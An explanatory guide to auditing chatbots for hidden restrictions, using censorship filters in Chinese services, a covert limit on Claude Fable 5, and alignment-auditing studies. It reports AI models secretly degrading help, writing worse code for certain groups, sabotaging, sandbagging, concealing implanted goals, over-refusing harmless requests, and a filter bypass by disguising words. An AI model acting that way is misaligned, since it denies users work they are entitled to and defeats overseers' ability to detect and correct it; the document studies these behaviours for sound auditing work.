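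The same safeguard can also look different on different routes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes outside evaluators' tests of Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answered requests that the safeguards flagged. In the API, flagged requests got a refusal unless the evaluator had switched on a fallback. One evaluator, Vals AI, reported 93.18 percent accuracy on graduate-level science questions with the fallback on and 55.56 percent when it counted refusals as failures. Someone who compared the app with the API could have mistaken this gap for a difference in the model's knowledge of science.

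The auditor should therefore change one thing at a time. If the provider publishes the app's system prompt, the auditor can add it to a downloaded copy of the same version. If the Corran refusals rise from 35 to 61 percent, the prompt is enough to explain the difference. If they stay at 35 percent, the auditor can check the app's filters and routing next.

### Filters around five Chinese chatbots

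In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) found filters by reading the data passing between chatbot websites and the user's browser. They tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Kimi, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Over a week in March 2025, their software typed all 240 versions into each website five times, starting a new chat for each question. It recorded what the user would see and decrypted the traffic.

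The two records sometimes differed. When the software submitted a question about who leads China, Qwen sent the browser an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content. The model had already generated the answer, so neither a lack of knowledge nor a trained refusal can explain why the user didn't see it.

Codes in the traffic often showed where the block happened. DeepSeek normally ended an answer with the code "stop" but ended a blocked one with "content_filter". Qwen's error messages showed whether the block came at the input or output stage. Without seeing the traffic, a user couldn't have told some of DeepSeek's blocks from ordinary refusals by the model.

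All five services had filters that could block a question before the model answered it, and others that could block the answer. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some requests after searching the web but before sending any of the answer. The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once in five tries.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
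|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Input filters were far more consistent than output filters. Qwen's input filter blocked 33 of the 240 versions, on all 165 tries. Kimi's output filter blocked 82 versions, but only on 203 of 410 tries. Across the services, only 29 of 349 output-blocked queries were blocked every time. This makes sense because an input filter checks the same question on each try, while an output filter checks a new answer that may or may not contain a forbidden phrase. An auditor who can't read the traffic can still use this pattern as a clue to where the restriction sits, although the model itself can also refuse a question every time.

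The models refused some questions themselves. DeepSeek's model refused 36 times in 1,200 tries, compared with 230 blocks by its filters. The filters may have intercepted other questions that the model would have refused. All 36 refusals used identical wording, so canned denials can come from a model itself. The models refused the affected questions inconsistently, in about three of five tries.

Some restrictions may have changed an answer's content without blocking it. When the researchers asked in Simplified Chinese why China had dismissed its foreign minister Qin Gang, Qwen described a "normal cadre rotation" in one of five tries. In the other four, it mentioned his dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair. Comparing the screen with the traffic couldn't have revealed this, because the user received exactly what the model wrote.

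The filters also complicate comparisons between languages. For each of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, the input filter blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Qwen's filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, yet the service usually answered them in Chinese. An auditor who saw only what appeared on screen might attribute this difference to the model's training text, even though the filter had blocked the English questions before the model could answer.

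Web search could also mislead an auditor. Among questions not blocked at input, DeepSeek answered 22.4 percent of the time after completing a search and 88.3 percent of the time when it skipped one. The service controlled when searches ran, so the more sensitive questions may have led to more searches. But comparing an app that searches with an API that doesn't could produce a large gap even if both use the same model.

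The study had no control topics, so the table doesn't measure how much more the services block political questions than others. Controls are less important for locating a filter, because the traffic codes record its action directly. The codes don't show what rule the filter follows, but general caution is a poor explanation for blocking the name of China's leader. The researchers could also get around the filters for every blocked question by disguising sensitive words, and the services then gave relevant answers. This is good evidence that the filters had been withholding answers the services could provide.

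Ablove and colleagues ran the main test from their American university and repeated parts of it in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, where they saw similar blocking. They did not test from mainland China. They note that the open-source versions of the models lack the external filters, so an audit of downloaded weights would miss most of what this study found.

### Restrictions in the prompt and the router

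A restriction in a system prompt is much easier to confirm when the provider lets users read the prompt. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction, blamed an employee for adding it without approval, and said the company had removed it.

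Finding the line in the system prompt showed where the restriction was without a statistical test. It also showed that somebody had intended the restriction, although Babuschkin denied that Musk was involved. Users who hadn't read the prompt would still have received answers based on a filtered set of sources. An auditor using the API with a different system prompt might have missed the restriction.

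OpenAI had partly disclosed its routing of sensitive conversations before users noticed it. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later that month, users complained about the answers they got while using GPT-4o. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirming that OpenAI was testing a router that could switch models for a single message on "sensitive and emotional topics". ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

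The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", and that Turley's description covered more conversations than the "acute distress" OpenAI had first mentioned. One user's write-up, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, attributes the discovery to model labels in ChatGPT's usage data. OpenAI's confirmation is much stronger evidence than that write-up, but the labels show why an auditor should save technical records along with the answers. An auditor who saw only that GPT-4o's tone changed when users discussed grief might have looked for the cause in GPT-4o's training, even though a different model had written the replies.

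### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with both visible and invisible restrictions. Its launch post described automated checks for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic visibly rerouted flagged requests to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and expected this to happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

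The post listed the areas these checks covered but left out the covert weakening of Fable's help with frontier AI development, which appeared only in the 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which applied the limit to requests such as building the systems used to train large models. The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

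Anthropic's stated concern was that Fable could help other developers build powerful AI systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also affect people willing to break the terms. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's later explanation for hiding the limit. People can probe a visible safeguard for ways around it, so making one robust takes longer. Anthropic believed it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few harmless requests caught by mistake.

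Critics objected to both the limit and the secrecy. Goldman quoted the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, who called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while obstructing others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about medical research that relies on AI.

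Secrecy also made Anthropic's claim about mistaken flags hard to check, because users couldn't report weakened answers they didn't know about. When Anthropic reversed course, it announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. It called the hidden version "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might now see more mistaken flags. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely, but the change only made it visible. Anthropic still applies the restriction to a narrow set of tasks, now using Claude Opus 5 as the substitute, and labels each answer with the model that wrote it.

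The restriction became known through a paragraph in the system card, not through a pattern that users had found in Fable's answers. The backlash to that paragraph began within hours of the launch. Anthropic replaced the paragraph on 11 June and recorded the change in the card's changelog. Someone who reads only the current description will find a visible safeguard, so an auditor should save dated copies of such documents.

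Testing Fable through several routes would probably not have exposed the original limit. Outsiders couldn't download its weights, and Anthropic controlled both the app and the API. The limit was also designed to give users an ordinary-looking answer, with no error message or change of model. An outsider without the system card would have had to notice that the answers were worse.

### How many tasks it takes to detect worse work

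Suppose Fable normally completes 70 percent of a set of engineering tasks, and the auditor wants to know whether it does worse on the suspected ones. If the auditor scores each task as a success or failure, a standard approximation gives the number of tasks needed in each group:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the normal success rate and d is the drop that the auditor wants to detect. The 16 comes from rounding up 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², the value for a test at the usual 5 percent threshold with an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. With p = 0.7, the formula gives:

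| Drop in success rate | Tasks in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 84 |
| 10 points | 336 |
| 5 points | about 1,340 |
| 2 points | 8,400 |

Halving the drop quadruples the number of tasks needed to detect it, and each task must be different. Writing and grading 84 tasks about building training systems would be a serious project for a small team, and few outsiders could manage 1,340.

The figures in the table also depend on the safeguard flagging every suspected task. If it flags only half of them and cuts their success rate by 20 points, the average drop is 10 points and the auditor needs 336 tasks per group. Random testing would be impractical because it would include so few affected requests. If a safeguard affected 0.03 percent of the requests in a group, a 20-point drop on those requests would lower the overall success rate by 0.006 points, and the auditor would need about 930 million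 requests in each group.

Even a clear drop could occur simply because the suspected tasks are harder. One way to check is to give both sets of tasks to a second model and compare the two models' drops, a method called difference-in-differences. Using four groups instead of two adds random variation, so each group must be twice as large. If both models have success rates near 70 percent, detecting a 20-point loss takes about 168 tasks per group, or about 670 graded answers in total. Detecting a 5-point loss takes about 2,690 tasks per group, or about 10,750 graded answers.

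Anthropic's tests show how little a restriction can change an average score. Anthropic ran 89 programming tasks five times each on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, which uses the same weights with fewer safeguards. Mythos scored 88 percent and Fable 84.3 percent, although the safeguards had switched Fable to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 percent of its trials. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 percent by itself, so a switch often made no difference to the result. If the trials are treated as independent, the formula gives about 1,400 trials per model to detect a 3.7-point difference reliably, and Anthropic ran 445. The restriction would have been hard to detect from the scores, but it was immediately visible in the record of each switch.

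### DeepSeek's code and political words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a loss of code quality detected from the model's behaviour. The security company asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code for 50 tasks while varying the description of the customer in the system prompt. It tested 121 descriptions, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", and sent each combination of task and description five times, making 30,250 requests per model. The researchers ran the open weights themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not have affected the results.

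When the prompt described no customer, 19 percent of R1's answers contained severe security flaws. The share rose to 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this rise of 8.2 percentage points an increase of almost 50 percent, measured relative to the 19 percent baseline.

That figure is weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests, because each description had only 250 answers (50 tasks × 5 tries). If the 19 percent also comes from 250 answers and all the answers are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points and a z-score of about 2.2. About six of the 120 descriptions compared with the baseline would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. The wider pattern is more persuasive, because CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for descriptions mentioning Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet,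 and results that arose by chance would be unlikely to all involve subjects sensitive in China. However, the company doesn't publish the intervals or say how it corrected for so many comparisons.

The grading seems reasonably sound. A language model scored the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also scored. But that figure covers all subjects together, so it doesn't rule out that the grading model scored code for Uyghur groups more harshly. Hiding the customer's description from the grading model would test this.

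R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1's reasoning included a note that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical request and a detailed plan, but its answer was a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike had removed the provider's filters from the test, so the refusals must come from the weights. They are much stronger evidence of a restriction than the insecure code.

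CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association then affected unrelated work. Researchers have seen similar effects in experiments on emergent misalignment, where training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly elsewhere. If CrowdStrike is right, someone may have intended the refusals but not the flaws in the code. Fable's developer, by contrast, stated in its own document that it meant to reduce the quality of the help.

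DeepSeek made a smaller version of R1 by training Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found that this version often showed even stronger biases than R1. If the original Llama doesn't write worse code for the same customers, the smaller model probably learned the tendency from R1's answers. That wouldn't show whether anyone at DeepSeek intended the effect.

The description might also affect the code for ordinary reasons. A programmer might write different code for an industrial control system than for a football fan club, although CrowdStrike argues that the customer's identity is irrelevant to the task. The fairest comparison keeps the type of customer fixed and changes only the place or group. CrowdStrike's list of descriptions includes groups run by the Islamic State, but its post gives no figure for the code R1 wrote for them. If that code is equally insecure,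 a learned negative association with certain groups would explain the flaws better than a restriction on subjects that are sensitive in China.

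## How often audits find a restriction that is known to exist

An audit of the Corran chatbot may miss a restriction or report one that doesn't exist. The auditor can't use Corran to measure how often either error occurs, because its developer hasn't disclosed the chatbot's restrictions. Researchers therefore need to test the method on models whose restrictions they already know.

Such a trial should measure two rates. The detection rate is the share of real restrictions that the method finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unrestricted topics or models that it wrongly flags. Both are needed because a method that flags everything would find every restriction. Researchers can test the method on a model whose developer published its safety training data, or on one they have trained to have a hidden behaviour.

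### Searching for topics that a model refuses

Most of the audits described so far began with a suspected topic. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a crawler that searches for refused topics without a starting list. It asks the model about "a sensitive topic" and supplies the first words of the reply, a technique called prefilling. Those words introduce a list of topics to avoid, which the model then continues.

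After software removes duplicates, the model writes six requests for help with each listed topic and tries to answer them without a forced beginning. If it refuses at least three of the six, the crawler records the topic and uses it to prompt another list. The separate check is essential because a model forced to continue a list of forbidden topics will probably name topics whether or not it refuses them.

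The researchers tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an open model with public safety data covering 36 topics, including hate speech, copyright and requests to describe a dream. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of these topics within 1,000 prompts. The breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches the 83 percent detection rate in the results. Most of the topics it missed were types of request, such as asking the model to share a challenge, rather than subjects.

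Asking Tulu what it refuses revealed 28 topics and took fewer prompts than the crawler, so this trial is weak evidence that the crawler is better than asking. Tulu may be an unusually easy test if nobody trained it to conceal what it refuses. The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where direct questions failed to reveal the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

### What the Tulu result does not measure

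The trial measured how many published topics the crawler found, but not how many of its reported topics were wrong. Three refusals out of six can happen by chance. If a model refuses 10 percent of requests about an ordinary topic, that topic has a 1.6 percent chance of reaching three refusals, so testing 1,000 such topics would produce about 16 false alarms. At a refusal rate of 20 percent, there would be about 100. The rule also misses real restrictions. If the model refuses 40 percent of requests about a restricted topic, that topic would fail to reach three refusals more than half the time.

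Some of the crawler's outputs are clearly not topics. The list for DeepSeek-R1-70B includes "Any possible problems" and a stock apology for not having learned to answer a question.

Training a model to refuse one thing can make it refuse others, so a topic that an audit reports outside Tulu's 36 is not necessarily a false alarm. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training on harmful political requests alone. In the strongest version, refusals of the harmless requests in XSTest rose from 2 to 74 percent. An auditor can check whether a refusal is real by testing the topic again.

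The 36 topics are also broad. The crawler can find "violence and physical harm" through any of hundreds of examples, but a rule about Corran concerns one company among thousands. An auditor could improve the odds of finding it by starting the crawl from supermarkets. Even then, as Rager and colleagues note, the crawler finds only what the model can put into words, so a model might refuse every Corran leaflet without listing Corran as a forbidden topic.

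Finally, the crawler counts only refusals, so a chatbot that writes the leaflet but leaves out the tribunal ruling would pass. Answers from DeepSeek-R1-70B show why this matters. The model often skipped its written reasoning before refusing, and the researchers checked how well empty reasoning predicted a refusal in a balanced set of 300 answers. The reasoning was empty in 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the answers with empty reasoning were refusals. If half of the 300 were refusals, 144 refusals and 96 other answers had empty reasoning, so 64 percent of the answers that weren't refusals had it too. Some of those were short and harmless, while others were longer and followed the Communist Party's position.

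### Running the crawler on related models

Rager and colleagues also ran the crawler on Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1-70B and Perplexity's R1-1776-70B. All four refused to help with crimes such as fraud and human trafficking. They differed much more on politics. DeepSeek-R1-70B refused all twelve groups of topics that the researchers classed as sensitive to the Communist Party, including Taiwan, protests and the COVID-19 pandemic, while Llama and Claude Haiku answered.

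Llama is the most informative comparison because DeepSeek made R1-70B by training Llama further, so missing pretraining text can't easily explain why only R1-70B refuses. DeepSeek's further training is the likely cause, although the crawler can't show whether anyone intended the refusals. The two searches differed slightly because the researchers put the forced words in R1-70B's reasoning but in Llama's answer.

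R1-1776, Perplexity's uncensored version of the DeepSeek model, refused none of the sensitive groups at full precision. A compressed version, which stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, refused ten. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed version skipped its reasoning and apologised, while the full version described the protests and the people who led them.

Compression is supposed to save computing power without changing what a model does. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's API had been serving the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the full-precision version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Perplexity apparently missed a restriction that paying customers encountered because it had tested only the full-precision version, and an auditor who did the same would have missed it too.

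### Hidden behaviours that researchers implant

Published safety data mostly cover refusals that a developer is willing to admit to. To test whether auditors can find something a model conceals, researchers have to implant it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, one group trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used for its training and to keep this goal secret. Four other teams, who didn't know the goal, then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the goal.

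Human teams can't replay the game once they know the answer, so in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave the same model to AI investigators. A single investigator with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal 13 percent of the time. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised this to 42 percent. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigators.

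Testing a specific suspicion was easier. When researchers told another AI agent which behaviour to look for, it built tests that distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88 percent of runs. Someone who already suspects a rule about Corran has the same advantage. A third agent, searching without a suspicion, found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many conversations it flagged. A comment on the LessWrong version of the post lists deliberately poor research work among the behaviours missed, which would be worrying for anyone hoping to detect a hidden limit like the one on Claude Fable 5.

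In AuditBench, a larger trial, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or withholding information from users who might harm animals. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

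The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 percent without access to the target's internals. This tool used another model to write many fragments of raw text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format.

Five other tools read or altered the model's internal activity. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

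| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Change from adding internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Example answers | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Example answers | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Good and bad answers | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Good and bad answers | −3.8 points |

Across the four types, the average change is almost exactly zero, but internal evidence can still help. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 14 after adding a tool that describes internal activity in words. Another tool, which pushed models towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the models admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued those faults.

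The investigator was also a small model that often used its tools badly, so a more capable one might benefit more from internal access. In the original auditing game, Anthropic found that internal tools and searches of the training data were key to success. The value of access seems to depend on both the investigator and the model under test.

Success rates also varied widely between behaviours. Using chat alone, auditors identified the animal-welfare behaviour, the closest of the 14 to a topic restriction, in 60 of 64 runs. They rarely identified the behaviour of a model that praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other people normally. If the Corran restriction applied only to users who said they were journalists, an auditor might never trigger it.

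### Whether implanted behaviours resemble real ones

Implanted behaviours may be easier to find because researchers usually add them through brief, narrow training, which can leave clear traces in a model's internal activity. Training on documents that describe a behaviour may also teach the model to describe it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, before any models were trained not to confess, those trained on documents confessed on about 51 percent of prompts, compared with 9 percent for those trained on conversations.

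Side effects of training can also reveal an implant. In an early version of AuditBench, a mistake in the training data made some models write the user's next message as well as their own. The researchers found this in about a fifth of the transcripts they scanned, almost all from models trained on good and bad answers. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Without this correction, an investigator might have recognised an altered model from its odd formatting without knowing anything about its hidden behaviour.

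Other features make the trials harder than a real audit. AuditBench models were trained to resist confessing, whereas a company may never have trained its chatbot to deny a restriction. The investigator also starts without knowing what to look for, while a real auditor may have a clue, such as a censorship law, a large customer or a line in a safety document. All of these implants are in the models' weights, so the trials don't measure how often audits detect filters and routers, which are often easier to recognise.

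The 58 percent detection rate therefore can't simply be applied to the Corran chatbot. It comes from one kind of investigator searching for 14 particular behaviours. Even within AuditBench, the average rate across tools ranged from 22.2 percent for the hardest type of model to 51.3 percent for the easiest.

### Counting false alarms

AuditBench doesn't provide a false-alarm rate. All 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour, and the investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, with no penalty for wrong ones. An investigator that always guessed flattery, self-promotion and eight other common faults would sometimes succeed without finding any evidence. Running AuditBench's investigator on the original Llama would show how often it makes the same guesses about an unaltered model.

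Some smaller trials do include models without the hidden behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher who didn't know which was which read reports and transcripts from an automated auditor and correctly identified all five within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging thousands of conversations hid the clear evidence it had recorded against the other two. Averaging could also hide a soft omission that affects a few Corran questions.

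The researcher flagged neither of the two benign models, but a method that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both one time in four. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could recognise models that deliberately underperform. In a trial round, the auditors had 40 person-hours to study five models, and correctly gave all three benign ones a low probability of sandbagging (15, 15 and 30 percent). The researchers acknowledge that this was fairly easy because the benign models had no misleading quirks added. The model that received 30 percent had repeatedly left curly brackets unclosed. Real chatbots have many such habits, and an auditor looking for sabotage could easily misread them.

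In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues paired each of five altered models with a control trained on the same user requests. The altered models misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. The researchers tried ten prompting attacks on every model, with 100 answers per attack, and couldn't distinguish the altered models from the controls.

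They then trained each model on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour, letting only a small fraction of its weights change. In all five pairs, the altered model learned the behaviour faster than its control. This method could help an auditor who can't guess what triggers a restriction, but the auditor must be able to train the model and have examples of the suspected behaviour. Kane and colleagues state that they haven't established how often the method misses a behaviour or falsely detects one.

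### Confirming what a search finds

An auditor who searches many topics should treat the results as suspicions and test them on fresh prompts. In the earlier example, a model refuses 10 percent of requests on each of 1,000 ordinary topics, and about 16 topics reach three refusals out of six. Their refusal rates appear to be 50 percent or more because they were selected for having an unusually high number of refusals by chance.

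The auditor should set those answers aside and write 20 new requests for each reported topic. Suppose the auditor keeps a topic only if the model refuses at least seven of them. If the answers are independent, an ordinary topic has a 0.24 percent chance of being kept, so probably none of the 16 will be, while a topic that the model really refuses half the time has a 94 percent chance. The new requests need new wording, because repeating the originals would also repeat any phrase that triggered the refusals. New runs are just as important when the suspected restriction appears as poor work instead of refusals. In the sandbagging trial, the auditors found errors that looked deliberate but didn't recur consistently, and they judged the evidence suspicious but not conclusive.

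Fresh prompts can show that a refusal is real, but not that it is unusual. To check that, the auditor should run the same search on a model without the suspected restriction, preferably a close relative, such as Llama for DeepSeek-R1-70B. The auditor should then test both models on every topic found in either search. Otherwise, a topic that both models refuse could look specific to one of them because the other search missed it.

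Suppose the Corran chatbot refuses 40 topics after this check and the comparison model refuses 33 of them. The other seven may not mean much, since two ordinary models might easily differ by that many. A search on a third model would show how large such differences usually are. But if all seven concerned Corran and its subsidiaries, chance would be a poor explanation.

An auditor can measure the error rates of the whole procedure by testing it on models whose restrictions are already known. A colleague could prepare 40 copies of an open-weight model, give 20 of them a system prompt forbidding criticism of one supermarket chosen at random, and leave the rest unchanged. If the auditor, working only from the answers, finds 14 of the 20 restrictions and wrongly flags one of the 20 unrestricted copies, the detection rate is 70 percent and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. With only 20 copies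 of each kind, the 95 percent intervals are wide, roughly 48 to 85 percent for detection and 1 to 24 percent for false alarms. A one-line instruction may also be easier to detect than a trained tendency, so the auditor should repeat the trial with restrictions trained into the weights if possible.

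## Weighing the results in a worked case

Detection and false-alarm rates determine how strong a result is as evidence. A method that flags 70 percent of restricted models and 5 percent of unrestricted ones is 14 times as likely to flag a restricted model as an unrestricted one (70 / 5). This figure is a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

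The ratio alone doesn't give the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how likely the claim was beforehand. The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, a probability of 10 percent means odds of 10 / 90, or 0.11. Two formulas then do all the work:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

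probability = odds / (1 + odds)

### From suspicion to 96 percent

Suppose users complain that Tarn Chat, a chatbot from the company Tarn, avoids criticising Tarn's main investor, Merrow Holdings. Tarn publishes its model's weights, and other companies host copies. The case and its numbers are invented. The claim to test is that a hidden constraint limits criticism of Merrow, and the question of whether anyone intended that constraint comes later.

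The auditor starts with a 10 percent probability of hidden suppression. Tarn has a motive, and such restrictions exist, since xAI confirmed that Grok's system prompt had once included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk of spreading misinformation. But most complaints about chatbots probably have more ordinary causes.

In the first test, Tarn Chat refuses 36 percent of requests for criticism of Merrow and 12 percent of the same requests about other large investors. The auditor estimates that a gap this large would appear in 80 percent of cases with a constraint and 40 percent of cases without one, so the ratio is 2. Out of 100 similar complaints, 10 would involve a constraint, and 8 of those would show the gap. So would 36 of the other 90. Of the 44 complaints that show the gap, 8 would involve a constraint, or 18 percent. The formulas give the same answer (0.11 × 2 = 0.22,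 and 0.22 / 1.22 = 18 percent).

The auditor then runs three more checks. Each pair of probabilities in the table takes the earlier results as given.

| Result | Probability with a constraint | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | | | | 0.11 | 10% |
| Tarn Chat refuses criticism of Merrow more often | 80% | 40% | 2 | 0.22 | 18% |
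| Only Tarn's models show the gap | 75% | 15% | 5 | 1.11 | 53% |
| The model passes a knowledge test on Merrow | 90% | 45% | 2 | 2.22 | 69% |
| The same weights answer freely on another host | 60% | 6% | 10 | 22.2 | 96% |

If Merrow's lawsuits made every model answer more cautiously, other developers' models would probably show the gap too, so its absence there has a ratio of 5. The knowledge test has a smaller ratio because a model would often have information about a large investor whether or not anyone restricted the model.

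The last check has the highest ratio because most of the remaining innocent explanations, such as slanted training text and general caution, work through the weights and would also affect the copy on the other host. The probability of this result if there is a constraint is only 60 percent because Tarn could have trained the restriction into the weights, and then the other host's copy would refuse too.

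### What each check was worth

If the auditor left out one check, the final probability would be 69 percent without the other-host check, 82 percent without the comparison with other developers' models, and 92 percent without either of the checks with a ratio of 2. The other-host check was therefore the strongest evidence, although the comparison between developers moved the probability further (34 percentage points against 27). Percentage points are a poor measure of evidence because the same ratio moves a probability less when that probability is already high.

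The raw gap was weak evidence of a constraint because it would often appear without one. Users had already complained about refusals, so a test was likely to find some. Even if every constraint produced such a gap, the likelihood ratio could be no higher than 2.5 (100 / 40). Sending ten times as many requests would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't change this limit.

Better controls would strengthen the evidence. If the auditor compared Merrow only with investors facing similar lawsuits, a gap this large might appear in 10 percent of cases without a constraint rather than 40 percent, which would raise the ratio from 2 to 8. An auditor can estimate that percentage by testing investors that have no stake in Tarn but have drawn similar complaints. If 5 out of 50 show a gap as large as Merrow's, 10 percent is a reasonable estimate.

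### When the numbers change

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one is calculated given the earlier results, because two checks with the same flaw can both mislead for the same reason. Suppose Tarn Chat's system prompt forbids criticism of any company under investigation, and Merrow is under investigation while most of the comparison investors aren't. If the auditor tested Tarn Chat through its app but tested the other developers' models and the other host's copy without a system prompt, the gap would appear in Tarn Chat but not in the others. Both checks would then seem to support a rule specific to Merrow, though none exists.

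If this possibility gives a model without a constraint a 30 percent chance of passing the last check, instead of 6 percent, the check's ratio falls from 10 to 2. If the last check is certain to repeat the earlier result, its ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence. The auditor could remove the flaw by giving every model the same system prompt.

The starting figure also matters. A sceptic who thinks such restrictions are very rare might start at 1 percent:

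| Last check | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, independent of the others | 96% | 67% |
| Passes, but shares a flaw with an earlier check | 82% | 29% |
| Fails | 49% | 8% |

The four independent ratios multiply to 200, and the sceptic would need a combined ratio of about 1,900 to reach a probability of 95 percent. If an auditor publishes the ratios as well as the final probability, readers can apply the ratios to their own starting estimates.

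In the last row, the model refuses on the other host too. This would happen in 40 percent of cases with a constraint and 94 percent without one, a ratio of 0.43. The refusal lowers the probability of a constraint from 69 to 49 percent but doesn't clear Tarn, because the constraint may be in the weights. The refusal would be stronger evidence against a constraint if the auditor already had reason to think that any constraint was in the app. If 95 percent of constraints would then disappear on another host, the refusal would lower the probability to 11 percent.

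Most of these ratios are judgments, so the auditor should also check how much the result changes if the ratios are lower. Halving all four gives a combined ratio of 12.5 and a final probability of 58 percent.

### Writing the finding

The finding should claim only the steps that the evidence supports. The table gives three versions, from weakest to strongest.

| Steps of the claim | Wording | What to publish with it |
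|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: the answers differ because of the topic | "From 2 to 13 November 2026, Tarn Chat 4.1 refused 36 percent of requests for criticism of Merrow and 12 percent of otherwise identical requests about eight other investors. The gap was 24 points (95 percent interval: 12 to 36)." | Version, dates, app or API, settings, every prompt, number of tries, scoring method |
| 1 to 4: a specific restriction holds back an answer the model could give | "Tarn Chat withholds criticism of Merrow that its model can write. The likeliest cause is a restriction in Tarn's service that its published rules don't mention." | All of the above, plus the comparison models and host, the knowledge test, the starting figure, each ratio, and dated copies of Tarn's rules |
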